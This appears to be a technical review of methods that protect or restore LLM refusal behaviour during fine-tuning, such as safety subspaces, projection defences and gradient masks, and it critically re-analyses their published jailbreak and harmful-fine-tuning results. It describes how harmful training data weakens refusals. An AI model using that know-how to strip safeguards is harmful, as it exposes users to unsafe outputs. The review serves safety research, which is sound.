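With several directions, an orthonormal basis U replaces r and the projector becomes I − UUᵀ. Removing five of 4,096 directions changes an unrelated update so little that a defender can protect a whole cone, provided the directions are the right ones.

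Directions computed from harmful and harmless prompts may not stay accurate during training. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) recomputed the difference of means as they fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models on a mixture of logical reasoning and general dialogue. The direction turned away from its starting position in all three, most sharply during the first epoch. Zhao and colleagues saw little change in the refusal signal after training on harmful examples, so the amount of drift may depend on the data and the length of training. Some of the drift could also come from style and topic, which the difference of means includes when the prompts are not matched.

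Du and colleagues add a penalty on changes in rᵀh, the amount of r in the hidden states of the training answers. The penalty responds to changes from any layer, unlike a projector applied to one matrix. A moderate penalty weight of 0.1 or 0.2 reduced this drift and the loss of safety. Weights of 1 or 2 made the model even safer, but it learned less from the task.

### A contrast subspace for guard models

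In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) build a larger subspace for guard models, which screen prompts before they reach another model. They construct it in four steps for each layer they examine.

1. Record the hidden state at the last token for 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts.
2. Subtract the harmful mean from the harmful states and the harmless mean from the harmless states.
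3. Stack the results as rows of a matrix A, and add 32 copies of the difference between the two means, each multiplied by 5.
4. Keep the 32 strongest right singular vectors of A. These define the subspace, which stays fixed throughout fine-tuning.

The singular vectors of A are the eigenvectors of

AᵀA = S_H + S_B + 800ddᵀ,

where S_H and S_B measure the variation within each class and 800 is 32 × 5². The amplification is thus much stronger than the factor of 5 suggests. The distances and spreads that Hossain and colleagues report imply that d supplies roughly 95 percent of the total energy in the final layer of all three models they tested. The first singular vector is therefore almost exactly the difference of means.

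The other 31 vectors capture variation between prompts of the same class, such as differences between harmful topics, because step 2 has already removed the class means. Hossain and colleagues, however, describe all 32 as the directions that best discriminate between harmful and harmless prompts. The 80 slots contain only 38 different harmful prompts and 20 different harmless ones, which also limits these directions because A has rank at most 37 + 19 + 1 = 57.

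Training penalises movement of the hidden states within the subspace. Hossain and colleagues weight each direction in the penalty by what they call Fisher information, but their formula contains no gradients. It averages the squared activation along each direction, so it gives more weight to directions in which the hidden states are large, whether or not the output is sensitive to changes in those directions.

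They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples for three epochs, with and without the penalty. The table gives refusal rates and two measures of geometry in the final layer. Class distance is the length of d. CKA measures how similar the arrangement of hidden states is to that in the original model, and a value of 1 means the arrangement is the same.

| Model | Training | Refusals (%) | Class distance | CKA |
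|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Before | 85 | 12.19 | 1.00 |
| | Ordinary | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | With penalty | 75 | 11.36 | 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Before | 5 | 12.34 | 1.00 |
| | Ordinary | 15 | 9.97 | 0.83 |
| | With penalty | 25 | 11.25 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | Before | 35 | 11.03 | 1.00 |
| | Ordinary | 5 | 7.94 | 0.83 |
| | With penalty | 20 | 8.64 | 0.86 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning can destroy a guard model's safety geometry, but the exact zeros in their Granite result are suspicious. The cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned hidden states was also 0.00. All-zero hidden states would produce all of these values, so the result could plausibly reflect a numerical failure rather than a gradual loss of the boundary between classes.

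The refusal rates are weak evidence too. They come from a keyword search of answers to 20 prompts, so one answer changes the rate by five percentage points. A guard model is meant to output a verdict such as "unsafe", which a search for refusals can miss. This may be why LlamaGuard scored only 5 percent before training and appeared to improve after it.

A separate test of WildGuard used four benchmarks and another model as the judge. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 9.2 to 17.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning but was 3.6 percent with the penalty. This is better evidence that the method helps, but it does not show that the harmful-harmless contrast is responsible, because the comparison does not include models fine-tuned with a penalty on 32 random directions or on directions from harmless prompts alone.

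### Removing directions shared with useful answers

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) contrast whole subspaces instead of averages. They run Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests paired with refusals and on ordinary instructions paired with useful answers, and keep only the activations at answer tokens. For each weight matrix W with input activations X, they compute a singular value decomposition of the outputs WX on each dataset and keep the left singular vectors with the largest singular values. Li and colleagues use the same kind of output decomposition in SaLoRA, but without the ordinary instructions.

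Let Πˢ be the projector onto the strongest safety directions and Πᵘ the projector onto the strongest utility directions. Wei and colleagues isolate the matrix

(I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW.

Πˢ first keeps the part of W that writes to the safety directions, and I − Πᵘ then removes whatever that part shares with the utility directions. The paper calls the resulting rank-one components of W "safety-critical ranks".

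The second step is essential because, without it, the strongest safety direction was also vital for general ability. Deleting the part of W that writes to that direction cut average accuracy on six general tests from 58 to 38 percent, which is about the score from guessing, since three of the tests offer two choices and three offer four. After the separation, deleting the isolated part greatly weakened safety but left accuracy at 58 percent.

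The paper's figure of 2.5 percent for the share of safety-critical ranks corresponds to an upper limit of 100 out of 4,096 on the rank of the modification, not to a measurement of how many directions safety occupies. The main example combines the six strongest safety directions with the 96 strongest utility directions, so the isolated matrix has rank at most six, or 0.15 percent of 4,096. But the search range given in the paper would keep at least 96 directions of each kind, which rules out using only six safety directions, so one of the numbers may follow a different convention.

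A defender could turn the construction into an output-side restriction by finding an orthonormal basis Q for the columns of (I − Πᵘ)Πˢ and replacing ΔW with (I − QQᵀ)ΔW. Fine-tuning could then still use the utility directions, but safety would be less protected. Suppose the safety direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the utility direction is (1, 0). The restriction would block changes only in the second coordinate, which holds 36 percent of the safety direction's squared length. Fine-tuning could still change the first coordinate, which holds the other 64 percent.

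Wei and colleagues froze individual weights that mattered for safety instead of testing such a restriction, because they considered freezing ranks difficult. After training on 10 Alpaca examples, freezing 67 percent of the weights reduced the ASR from 53 to 23 percent. After training on 100 examples, it reduced the ASR only from 94 to 89 percent. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. A projector built from the isolated ranks might have the same problem, since it too leaves most of the network free to change.

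## Whether any of these subspaces is specific to safety

A subspace can protect refusals without being specific to safety. Blocking a random half of all directions would probably protect them somewhat, but would also block much of what the user wants the model to learn. Ponkshe and colleagues state two criteria that a genuine safety subspace should meet.

1. Updates that affect safety, whether they strengthen or weaken it, lie mostly inside the subspace.
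2. Updates for unrelated tasks lie mostly outside it, and projecting them onto the subspace leaves the model's safety unchanged.

The first criterion determines how much damage a defence can catch, and the second determines how much learning it gives up. The natural measure for both is the share of an update's squared norm that lies inside the subspace. Even a perfect safety subspace would not contain all of a harmful update, because the model also learns the length and style of the answers in the harmful training data.

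### Useful and harmful updates in the same directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each model, they computed the weight difference V and kept its k strongest output directions as the "top-k" subspace. As controls, they used k directions drawn at random from all the singular vectors of V ("random-k") and k directions from a random matrix ("random").

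They then fine-tuned all the weights of each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA, and separately on 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. They projected each weight update onto the subspaces, added the projection to the aligned weights, and measured the resulting model's accuracy on school mathematics and its harmfulness on AdvBench. GPT-4o mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

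The share of the update inside the subspace grew in proportion to k. It was the same for useful and harmful updates, and for top-k and the two controls. By this measure, the strongest directions of V meet neither criterion. The result also undermines the idea behind Safe LoRA's selection rule, because with a true projector the cosine score is the square root of this share and so would not distinguish harmful updates from useful ones.

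However, equal shares had different effects. The table shows the percentage of the full update's effect that remained when k was a quarter of its maximum, calculated from the published scores. A value of 100 percent would match ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy gain kept, top-k | Accuracy gain kept, random-k | Harmfulness rise kept, top-k | Harmfulness rise kept, random-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
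| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally and reflect the model's general sensitivity to change. Their results support the claim that both are amplified better than the claim that they are amplified equally. On average, choosing the top directions instead of random ones preserved 10 percentage points more of the accuracy gain and 21 points more of the rise in harmfulness. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and Qwen-2.5 7B gained only seven points of accuracy in total, so the difference between 10 and 21 points is weak evidence that the top directions have a special link to safety. If the link is real, it counts against projection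 onto V, because the projection keeps the directions in which harmful training does the most damage.

### Removing the directions

In their next experiment, which is closer to a real attack, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the update's components along the top directions of V. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen faster if those directions held the harmful part of the update. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

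The exact numbers are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the reported fraction is the share of directions removed or kept. It may be the share kept, since the captions of the tables for this experiment describe projection onto the subspace, and the scores rise with the fraction, whereas removing more directions should lower them. For Qwen-2.5 7B, reducing the fraction from 99 to 25 percent lowered accuracy from 78 to 75 percent and harmfulness from 1.67 to about 1.55. A random subspace at 25 percent gave the same accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.40, so the top directions of V offered no advantage under either interpretation.

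Some entries for Llama-2 also look like copying errors. In the mixed-data experiment, the top-k and random subspaces have identical harmfulness scores at all five fractions. At the three lowest fractions, both random controls also have the same scores as in the experiment on purely harmful data. The low random-k figure for Llama-2 in the table above comes from one of these entries, so it deserves less weight than the table's other figures.

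Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out changes in general knowledge and over-refusal as explanations for the pattern on the two smaller Qwen models. General knowledge stayed stable across all projections, at about 61 to 62 percent on MMLU for the 1.5B model and 64 to 65 percent for the 3B model. The models refused only 3 to 6 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. The team also applied the projection to ten layers of the 1.5B model, one at a time, and this did not separate safety from learning either.

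They also repeated the weight experiments on a Llama-3.2 1B model that they had trained for safety with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The training used 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. The results followed the same pattern, so the finding does not depend on supervised safety training, though they tested DPO on only one small model.

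### What the projection experiments cover

These experiments are strong evidence against treating the leading directions of V as a safety subspace, which is expected given what went into V. They are weaker evidence about a weight difference that comes only from safety training. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to isolate such a difference by fine-tuning the base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails and subtracting the base weights. But a base model trained on these answers also learns to answer questions in general, and the training made the models only slightly safer. Llama-2's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official chat model. A better test would start with an aligned model that could still become safer, train it only on safety, and subtract its original weights.

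In a matrix with 4,096 output directions, the smallest fraction tested, 1 percent, keeps 40 directions, and the next, 25 percent, keeps 1,024. Defences based on gradients and layer outputs usually protect between 8 and 64 directions, so the experiments provide little evidence about differences within that range.

The largest fraction, 0.99, also covers less of the output space than it appears to for some matrices, because Ponkshe and colleagues set k as a fraction of the matrix's shorter side. Two of the feed-forward matrices in each block of Llama-2 have 11,008 outputs and 4,096 inputs, so 0.99 gives 4,055 directions, or 37 percent of the output space. Projecting an unrelated update onto these directions would remove most of its squared norm. This probably explains why Llama-2's harmfulness reached only 3.15 at this setting, compared with 3.41 for the full update.

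Ponkshe and colleagues extend their conclusion to projection defences in general and name SaLoRA among the methods that rely on a safety subspace. But they did not test subspaces built from safety gradients or, as in SaLoRA, from a layer's outputs on harmful prompts. When SPF removed ten gradient directions during training on a mix of mathematics and harmful data, the model still learned mathematics while refusing harmful requests. This result is a counterexample to the broad claim that projection must sacrifice as much usefulness as it gains in safety, but it does not prove that the ten directions are specific to safety.

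### Overlap between whole updates

The top directions of V might be the wrong place to look, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared whole updates with one another, using a measure they call mode subspace overlap (MSO).

For each of two matrices, they keep the smallest number of left singular vectors that hold a chosen share of the energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are these vectors, then

MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖²_F / min(k₁, k₂),

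where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of vectors. MSO is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. For unrelated subspaces, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d, where d is the number of output dimensions.

They reasoned that alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so a shared safety subspace should make their updates overlap strongly. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the overlap between alignment and harmful updates was not the largest in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. With the models trained on safe BeaverTails answers, the safety and mathematics updates overlapped most. This is surprising because the safe and harmful examples came from the same dataset, which should have made their updates more alike.

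The useful and harmful updates in this comparison may overlap for reasons unrelated to what they teach. Both come from one short round of training with the same settings and starting weights, while V reflects a developer's entire post-training. Comparing the mathematics update with one from another harmless task, such as translation, would give a baseline for this effect. If two harmless updates overlapped no more than a harmless and a harmful one, the case for a general learning subspace would be stronger.

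The overlap expected by chance also rises with the size of the subspaces, as in the SPF paper's comparison of gradients, so ranking raw overlaps can mislead when the updates differ in rank.

### Overlap and linear separability

Ponkshe and colleagues also applied MSO to activations from the aligned model, the model trained on mathematics and the model trained on mixed data. They gave each model 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, and recorded the hidden state at the last generated token. The activation subspaces for mathematics and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some models they overlapped more than the subspaces for the two harmful datasets did with each other. The results were similar at earlier tokens, and when harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals replaced the mathematics prompts.

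They conclude from this that safety is not linearly separable. That doesn't follow, because two groups can share their main directions and still be easy to separate.

Suppose the hidden states have two coordinates. Harmful prompts give (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), and harmless prompts give (−3, 0.1) and (−3, −0.1). In both groups, the direction (1, 0) holds 99.9 percent of the energy, so at any energy threshold up to that level, both groups have the same one-dimensional subspace and the MSO is 1. Yet a linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly along that same direction by checking whether the first coordinate is above zero. MSO does not reflect this difference because a subspace contains both a vector and its negative.

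Two groups on the same side of zero can also have nearly the same main direction. If they lie near (10, 1) and (10, −1), their main directions have a cosine of 0.98, and the MSO for one direction each is 0.96. The large first coordinate could represent the chat template or another feature shared by all prompts. The second coordinate still separates the groups perfectly, but it contributes only about 1 percent of each group's energy. Subtracting each group's own mean before the decomposition would not help, because it removes the difference a classifier would use.

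The experiments on refusal directions and matched prompts showed that linear classifiers separate harmful from harmless prompts, although some rely more on phrasing than on harmfulness. The counterexample therefore undermines the claim that models have no linearly separable safety signal in their activations. It also weakens the corresponding claim about weights, because V and −V have an MSO of 1 even though one adds alignment and the other removes it.

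The projection experiments are unaffected, because they measure how behaviour changes when the directions are kept or removed. Projection ignores sign, so a defence that uses only a projector can't use the difference in sign that separates the two groups. A method that tracks the amount of a direction in the hidden state can use it, and so can one that adds a vector to the weights.

In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues state a narrower position. They accept that steering along a direction can control refusal in a particular model, but they deny that there is a small, stable subspace that uniquely encodes safety and that a defender could edit without affecting other abilities. The activation test doesn't establish even this narrower claim, but the weight experiments support it for the leading directions of V.

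### The case for an isolated subspace

*LSSF* claims almost the opposite, that a model's low-rank safety subspace stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general ability. The method builds on RESTA but adds only part of the safety vector to the fine-tuned model.

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on 500 harmful questions and answers for three epochs. Reverse the sign of the weight change to obtain the safety vector δ.
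2. Run the aligned model on 128 harmful questions with refusals, compute each layer's outputs WX, and standardise each column.
3. Keep the strongest left singular vectors of these outputs.
4. Project δ onto them and add the result to the fine-tuned model.

An entropy rule determines how many components to keep in each layer. A component with a share pᵢ of the energy contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to the entropy, and the method keeps components until their combined contributions exceed a chosen fraction of the total. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the contributions are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. A threshold of half the total therefore keeps two components, although the first alone has 70 percent of the energy. The rule gives weaker components more influence than an energy threshold would.

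The strongest evidence for isolation comes from an experiment that strengthened Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against jailbreaks. *LSSF* compares the model after full fine-tuning on jailbreak data with the original model plus only the projected part of the change made by fine-tuning. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Safe answers, jailbreaks | Safe answers, AdvBench | BBH | IFEval | MMLU |
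|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 87 | 68.3 | 81.7 | 69.1 |
| After jailbreak training | 92 | 98 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 69.1 |
| Original plus projected change | 92 | 98 | 68.5 | 81.9 | 69.2 |

Projection kept all of the safety gain and removed the loss of general ability. Deleting the change could not have done this, because the original model was less safe. DARE, a method that drops random entries of the change and rescales the rest, left BBH at 20.0 percent. MMLU never fell, which suggests that the training damaged instruction-following or the form of the answers more than knowledge.

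The same approach restored the safety of models after ordinary fine-tuning. After Llama-3.1 had learned to sort questions by topic, adding the full safety vector with RESTA reduced its accuracy from 63 to 25 percent. Adding the projected vector instead gave an accuracy of 64 percent and raised the share of safe answers on AdvBench from 4 to 100 percent.

These experiments show that the projected vector is useful, but not that its subspace is isolated. Projection also makes the vector smaller, and scaling down the full vector might also have reduced the harm to accuracy. The experiments need to compare the projected vector with the full vector scaled to the same norm and with a random projection of the same rank. The evidence for stability is also indirect. The repair works on several fine-tuned models, but the experiments don't measure how much the subspace before fine-tuning overlaps with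 the subspace after it.

*LSSF* also cites Wei and colleagues to support isolation, but it omits their step of removing what the safety directions shared with useful answers. Its projector is built only from harmful questions and refusals, so it probably includes such shared directions. A small safety change along a shared direction may still be harmless, even though removing all of the model's output along that direction is not.

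Step size also affects safety. An optional weighting multiplies each kept singular vector by a factor α before forming the projector, which scales the change along that direction by α². In a test with a low entropy threshold, safety approached that of the original aligned model only when α for the strongest direction exceeded 2.5, making the change along that direction more than six times as large. Accuracy on the user's task fell only slightly, but the scaled change is no longer a projection of the safety vector.

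### Safety adapters and the model's own weights

A different test is whether safety training interferes with directions the model already uses. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses, comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on a jailbreak benchmark and scores on two tests of general ability, all in percent.

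| Model and training | ASR | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |

Llama's MMLU score of 9.3 percent after full fine-tuning is far below chance, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. Mou and colleagues found that these models frequently refused harmless instructions, which probably explains much of the drop.

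To explain why LoRA does less damage, they compared each of the eight strongest input directions of the safety update with each of the eight strongest of the original weights W₀, and used the largest of the 64 cosines as the similarity. It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, even though the LoRA updates were larger in most layers. They conclude that LoRA places safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the model's existing abilities.

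A value below 0.1 is close to what chance would produce. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 attention and feed-forward matrices, so this method computes 14,336 cosines. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of that many cosines between unrelated directions would be about 0.06. The safety adapter may therefore simply be unrelated to W₀'s strongest directions.

LoRA's random initialization may explain this result. The adapter's input directions come from the matrix A, which starts at random. If a short training run changes A only a little, those directions stay mostly random whatever the task. Full fine-tuning has no such matrix, and its input directions come from the activations in the training data. Measuring the similarity with A at its initial values would show how much of the result comes from initialization.

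One comparison counts against this explanation. Mou and colleagues trained one adapter on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 coding examples. Both had higher similarity with W₀ than the safety adapter and reduced general performance more. Since all three adapters should begin with random input directions, the difference must come from training. But training on the finance and coding tasks may simply have moved A further, for example because their answers were longer or harder to learn.

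The largest cosine can also be small when the two subspaces overlap substantially. If all 64 cosines between the two sets of eight directions equal 0.1, the subspaces contain a pair of directions with a cosine of 0.8. The eight strongest directions are also a small part of what the model uses. A square, invertible W₀ responds to every input direction, so no update can be orthogonal to all the directions it uses.

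Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found a much smaller contrast. They trained 14-billion-parameter reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, then used four measures of how much the weight updates overlapped with the original weights, on both the input and output sides. LoRA's updates overlapped less than those from full fine-tuning in most modules, but the difference was sometimes small, and in a few modules LoRA's overlapped more.

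Xue and Mirzasoleiman also removed the part of the safety adapter that lay along the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original weights. This made the model less safe, and they had to enlarge what remained of the adapter by up to 25 percent to compensate. The removal would have changed almost nothing if the adapter had already been orthogonal to those directions, so some of the safety training used the model's main directions.

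LoRA's advantage may also depend on the model. In their experiments, LoRA made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and largely preserved their abilities in mathematics, science and coding. It did not give a good trade-off for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on instruction-following tasks. In their theory, this difference arises because reasoning is spread over more directions than instruction-following, so a low-rank update damages less of it. But the theory assumes that the safety task and the original task use perpendicular input subspaces, so it is not evidence that they do in a real model.

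### Adding safety and protecting it

The two sides tested different claims. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether one subspace contains the changes that make a model unsafe and excludes the changes that make it useful. *LSSF* and Mou and colleagues tested whether some update can make a model safer with little damage to its other abilities. Such an update can exist even if no such subspace does, because a model may have several ways to become safer or less safe.

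For example, suppose a model has three parameters (a, b, c) and refuses harmful requests when a + b is at least 1. It starts at (1, 0.5, 0). Training on mathematics lowers b by 1 and raises c by 1, giving (1, −0.5, 1). The sum a + b falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so the model stops refusing.

A safety patch that adds 1 to a restores the sum to 1.5. The patch is perpendicular to the mathematics update and leaves the new skill intact, as Mou and colleagues would predict. But protecting the direction of a during mathematics training would not have prevented any of the damage, which came through b. The patch's subspace therefore meets the second criterion but fails the first. Protecting b would have kept the refusals but also blocked half of the squared norm of the mathematics update, which is the trade-off Ponkshe and colleagues describe.

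Real models also seem able to learn refusal in more than one way. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that a rank-1 adapter was enough to make a 14-billion-parameter model refuse reliably, but full fine-tuning for refusal produced updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, and it roughly counts the directions that carry the update. Ordinary training therefore isn't limited to a low-rank update even when one would be enough, and the training that later weakens refusals need not be either.

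This difference makes safety easier to repair than to protect. A method that adds a safety vector needs only one way to strengthen refusals without doing much harm elsewhere, while a method that restricts fine-tuning has to block every way that training might weaken them. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples after harmless fine-tuning, whereas Wei and colleagues found that freezing most of the safety-relevant weights barely helped once the model had trained on 100 examples.

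## Combined methods and comparisons under one protocol

The table below lists what each construction requires. The method in the last row, WSR-Tune, comes from *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026). It takes its directions from activations and uses gradients to select which weights to freeze. "Harmless data" means data beyond the user's own training examples, except where noted in the table.

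| Method | Base checkpoint | Safety data | Harmless data | Subspace | Side | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Yes, or a substitute | None | None | Fixed | Output | Milliseconds per matrix, after training |
| *CSULoRA* | Yes | None | None | Fixed | Both | Matrix decompositions, after training |
| AsFT | Yes | None | None | Fixed | Output | A penalty at each step |
| SPF, by Zhang and colleagues | No | One refusal | None | Recomputed at each step | Output | 28 percent more GPU time |
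| SafeGrad | No | Harmful prompts, with refusals in one version | None | Recomputed at each step | All weights as one vector | Two to four times the memory use over time |
| SafeAnchor | No | 500 examples | Part of the 500 | Recomputed after each subject | Adapter parameters | Gradients for 500 examples per subject |
| GuardSpace | No | Two sets of 520 prompts | None | Fixed | Input | One pass over the prompts |
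| SaLoRA | No | About 300 prompts with safe answers | User's data, for initialization | Fixed | Output | One pass over the prompts |
| CWAC, by Peng and colleagues | No | Harmful prompts | Web text | Fixed | Input | A sparse autoencoder and a penalty at each step |
| Guard-model penalty, by Hossain and colleagues | No | 40 prompts | 40 prompts | Fixed | Hidden states | A penalty at each step |
| WSR-Tune, by Kim and colleagues | No | Harmful prompts with refusals | None | Fixed | Input, separately for each output | About 10 minutes before training |

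CWAC needs the most safety data by far. Peng and colleagues train its autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 70 percent of which come from harmful prompts that the model refuses.

### WSR-Tune

WSR-Tune has four steps for each weight matrix W.

1. Run the aligned model on harmful prompts with refusals, and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of H. The eigenvectors of HHᵀ form the columns of U. GuardSpace decomposes the same kind of matrix, but its inputs leave out the refusals.
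2. Rewrite the weights as W̃ = WU. Since U is orthogonal, W = W̃Uᵀ, and the model behaves exactly as before.
3. Score each entry of W̃ by the absolute value of its safety gradient, summed over the examples.
4. Freeze the 10 percent of entries with the highest scores and train the rest on the user's task.

In the new coordinates, the safety gradient G becomes GU. The entry of GU in row i and column j is Σₜ δₜᵢ(xₜᵀuⱼ), where δₜᵢ is the loss gradient at output i for token t. An entry therefore scores highly when the refusal depends on output i at tokens whose inputs have large components along uⱼ. Directions that are strong in every prompt, such as those for the chat template, tend to score higher whether or not they matter for safety.

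Freezing that entry keeps the response of output i to uⱼ fixed. For example, if uⱼ points along (1, 1), both original weights in row i can still change, but their changes must sum to zero, so an update of (0.3, −0.3) is allowed and (0.3, 0.1) is not. GuardSpace is coarser because it blocks a direction for every output of the layer at once.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then measured attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests from AdvBench, sent directly and through three jailbreak methods. They averaged the four results and counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a stock refusal phrase.

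| Method | Mean ASR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 20.78 | 41.17 |
| RESTA | 10.56 | 36.92 |
| AsFT | 5.27 | 19.71 |
| Protecting output directions, after Wei and colleagues | 15.11 | 39.42 |
| Same mask in the original coordinates | 9.17 | 40.41 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.90 | 38.99 |

AsFT was the safest method, but its accuracy was about half that of full fine-tuning. Part of that gap comes from LoRA, which Kim and colleagues used for AsFT but not for the baseline. Ordinary LoRA reached only 36.16 percent accuracy, with an attack success rate of 25.86 percent.

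The gradient mask provides most of WSR-Tune's benefit. In the original coordinates, the mask lowers ASR by 11.6 points. The change of basis lowers ASR by another 2.3 points but also reduces accuracy by 1.4 points.

Another of their experiments suggests that 2.3 points may be within the noise. They repeated the run after reordering the outputs and flipping the signs of some. This should select the same weights and produce the same trained model, because neither the scores nor the optimiser depends on the order or sign of the outputs. Yet ASR rose from 6.90 to 8.38 percent, and accuracy from 38.99 to 39.95 percent. The effect of the freeze ratio is also irregular. Freezing 1 percent of the entries gave an ASR of 6.82 percent, while freezing 30 percent gave 8.07 percent.

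Results from a version of Llama-2-7B that Kim and colleagues safety-tuned provide better evidence for the basis. Freezing 10 percent of the original weights gave an ASR of 33.95 percent, and freezing half of them gave 18.43 percent. WSR-Tune reached 14.67 percent while freezing only 10 percent, a difference too large for noise of this size to explain. The comparison does not include task accuracy, so it does not show how much each option reduced learning.

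The protected directions are only partly specific to safety. On examples not used to build the basis, they captured 53 percent of the activation energy for safety prompts and 36 percent for mathematics prompts. The original-coordinate mask captured 32 and 29 percent, respectively.

WSR-Tune helped less on models that lost little safety without it. ASR fell from 3.62 to 2.68 percent on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 5.37 to 4.99 percent on Gemma-2-9B, changes smaller than the gap between the two equivalent Llama runs. It fell much further on Llama-2-13B, from 10.04 to 1.35 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained on harder mathematics problems, WSR-Tune reduced ASR from 9.28 to 5.62 percent, with an accuracy of 13.70 percent. Ordinary LoRA with no defence had a similar ASR of 5.82 percent and a higher accuracy of 25.30 percent, so switching to LoRA would be better than adding WSR-Tune in this case.

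### The overall score and the missing rivals

Kim and colleagues rank methods by an "overall" score, the fall in attack success rate (ASR) plus the rise in accuracy, both in percentage points. This gives a one-point fall in ASR the same weight as a one-point rise in accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, WSR-Tune scores 5.24 and Lisa, which limits how far training drifts, scores 4.96. Lisa would rank first if a one-point fall in ASR counted as much as a 1.2-point rise in accuracy. The score also depends on the mix of attacks. The models almost never answered the direct requests, so including these requests shrinks every difference in ASR by a quarter.

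The main tables leave out Safe LoRA, SaLoRA, GuardSpace and SPF. The appendices give results for Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, and for WSR-LoRA, a version of WSR-Tune that freezes entries in the two adapter matrices. The table gives ASR and then accuracy, in percent. The Llama-3 models were trained on the harder mathematics problems and the others on GSM8K.

| Model | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | WSR-LoRA |
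|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.86, 36.16 | 8.27, 31.08 | 30.75, 38.74 | 7.42, 33.45 |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.59, 48.60 | 3.64, 42.30 | 17.82, 38.44 | 3.00, 44.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.23, 24.80 | 6.26, 23.04 | 9.35, 22.38 | 6.76, 25.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.82, 25.30 | 3.94, 22.04 | 6.56, 23.20 | 4.18, 24.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.11, 71.19 | 3.24, 73.74 | 4.40, 70.66 | 3.00, 73.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.92, 70.74 | 4.94, 69.29 | 11.32, 68.23 | 5.20, 70.81 |

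Safe LoRA and WSR-LoRA were about equally safe, and WSR-LoRA was more accurate on five of the six models. SaLoRA was less safe than undefended LoRA on four models. The GuardSpace team also failed to reproduce SaLoRA's advantage, but they trained on data that included harmful examples, which can't explain the result here. The type of attack may explain it, since Li and colleagues reported their main SaLoRA results on direct requests, while nearly all the successful attacks in this table were jailbreaks.

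The paper describes GuardSpace and SPF but reports no results for them. These two methods, which have some of the strongest published results, therefore remain untested under this protocol.

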